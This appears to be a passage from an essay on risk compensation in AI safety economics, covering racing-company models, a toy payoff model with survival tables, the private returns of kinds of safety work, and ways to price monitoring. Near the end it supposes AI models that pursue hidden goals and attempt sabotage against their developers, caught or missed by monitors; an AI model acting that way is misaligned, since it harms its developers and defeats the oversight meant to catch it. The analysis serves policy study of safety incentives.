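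In Gan's model of three racing companies, faster capability research offsets only part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the reduction is lost.

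Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, audits that improve safety could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

*Notes on risk compensation* works through a case in which the offset is total, even though the company has no rivals. Others do an amount of safety work *S*, and the company then chooses how capable to make its AI, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*). If there is no catastrophe, the company gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without advanced AI than a catastrophe, which counts as 0. Its expected payoff is

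*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The company chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, where the two rates are equal, or builds nothing if *S* is less than *k*. If *k* is 0, it chooses *C* = *S*, and the chance of survival is *e*^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work others do.

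| Safety work (*S*) | Survival if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = 0 and *C* can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| **2** | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| **4** | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| **8** | 37% | 42% | 69% |

In the second column of results, which probably describes most people's preferences better, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. At first the company builds nothing because the danger is too great, and it starts building once safety work has reduced the danger enough. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. In the last column, the company eventually can't make its AI any more capable, so further safety work reduces the risk. Even where survival stays at 37%, safety work lets the company build more capable AI at the same level of risk.

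A commenter on the essay objected that developers were showing little restraint, so they had little to give up. The essay's author broadly agreed about the present but expected stronger compensation once AI offered much greater benefits and carried larger risks. The partial pause at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that developers have begun to hold back at least a little.

Modeling Cooperation considers an overall increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because that result depends on restrictive assumptions. It could still happen if safety work made only the most dangerous option more attractive. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines this possibility for rival states. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% risk, and chooses the modest one. If research cuts the powerful system's risk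 to 12%, the state may switch to it, raising the risk of disaster from 5% to 12%.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. In their model, faster safety progress makes companies more willing to go slowly together, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

### Which safety work needs outside support

The table gives a rough judgement of how well different kinds of safety work pay.

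| Safety work | Private return | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer errors, better obedience** | High | Customers notice quickly |
| **Blocking harmful answers** | Moderate | It prevents lawsuits but annoys some users |
| **Protecting model weights** | Moderate | It guards trade secrets, though stopping a foreign government costs much more |
| **Testing for dangerous abilities** | Low | Customers see little difference, and a bad result can delay a release |
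| **Detecting hidden goals** | Low, but perhaps rising | Customers care more when models work for days without supervision |
| **Holding back a finished model** | Usually negative | Rivals may take the sales |

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that the amount of usefulness lost is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but may not be the main one. A measure that barely reduces usefulness could still fail because managers don't believe in the danger.

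Researchers could measure the gap between the private and public benefits of AI safety work as Parry and colleagues did for carbon. They would record what each safety measure costs, what it earns the developer, and how much it improves results on a test related to catastrophe, such as the share of sabotage attempts that monitors catch. Suppose a monitoring system costs $50 million a year, brings in $15 million of extra profit and saves $5 million on insurance. A grant could cover the remaining $30 million, or a law could require the developer to pay it. The developer could estimate the extra profit by offering the system to a random half of its business customers and comparing contract renewal rates between the two halves.

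Researchers would also need to watch what the developer did next. Better monitoring might cut the share of sabotage attempts that succeed from 10% to 1%. But if the developer then gave its models ten times as much unsupervised work, and they attempted sabotage ten times as often, just as many attempts would succeed as before.
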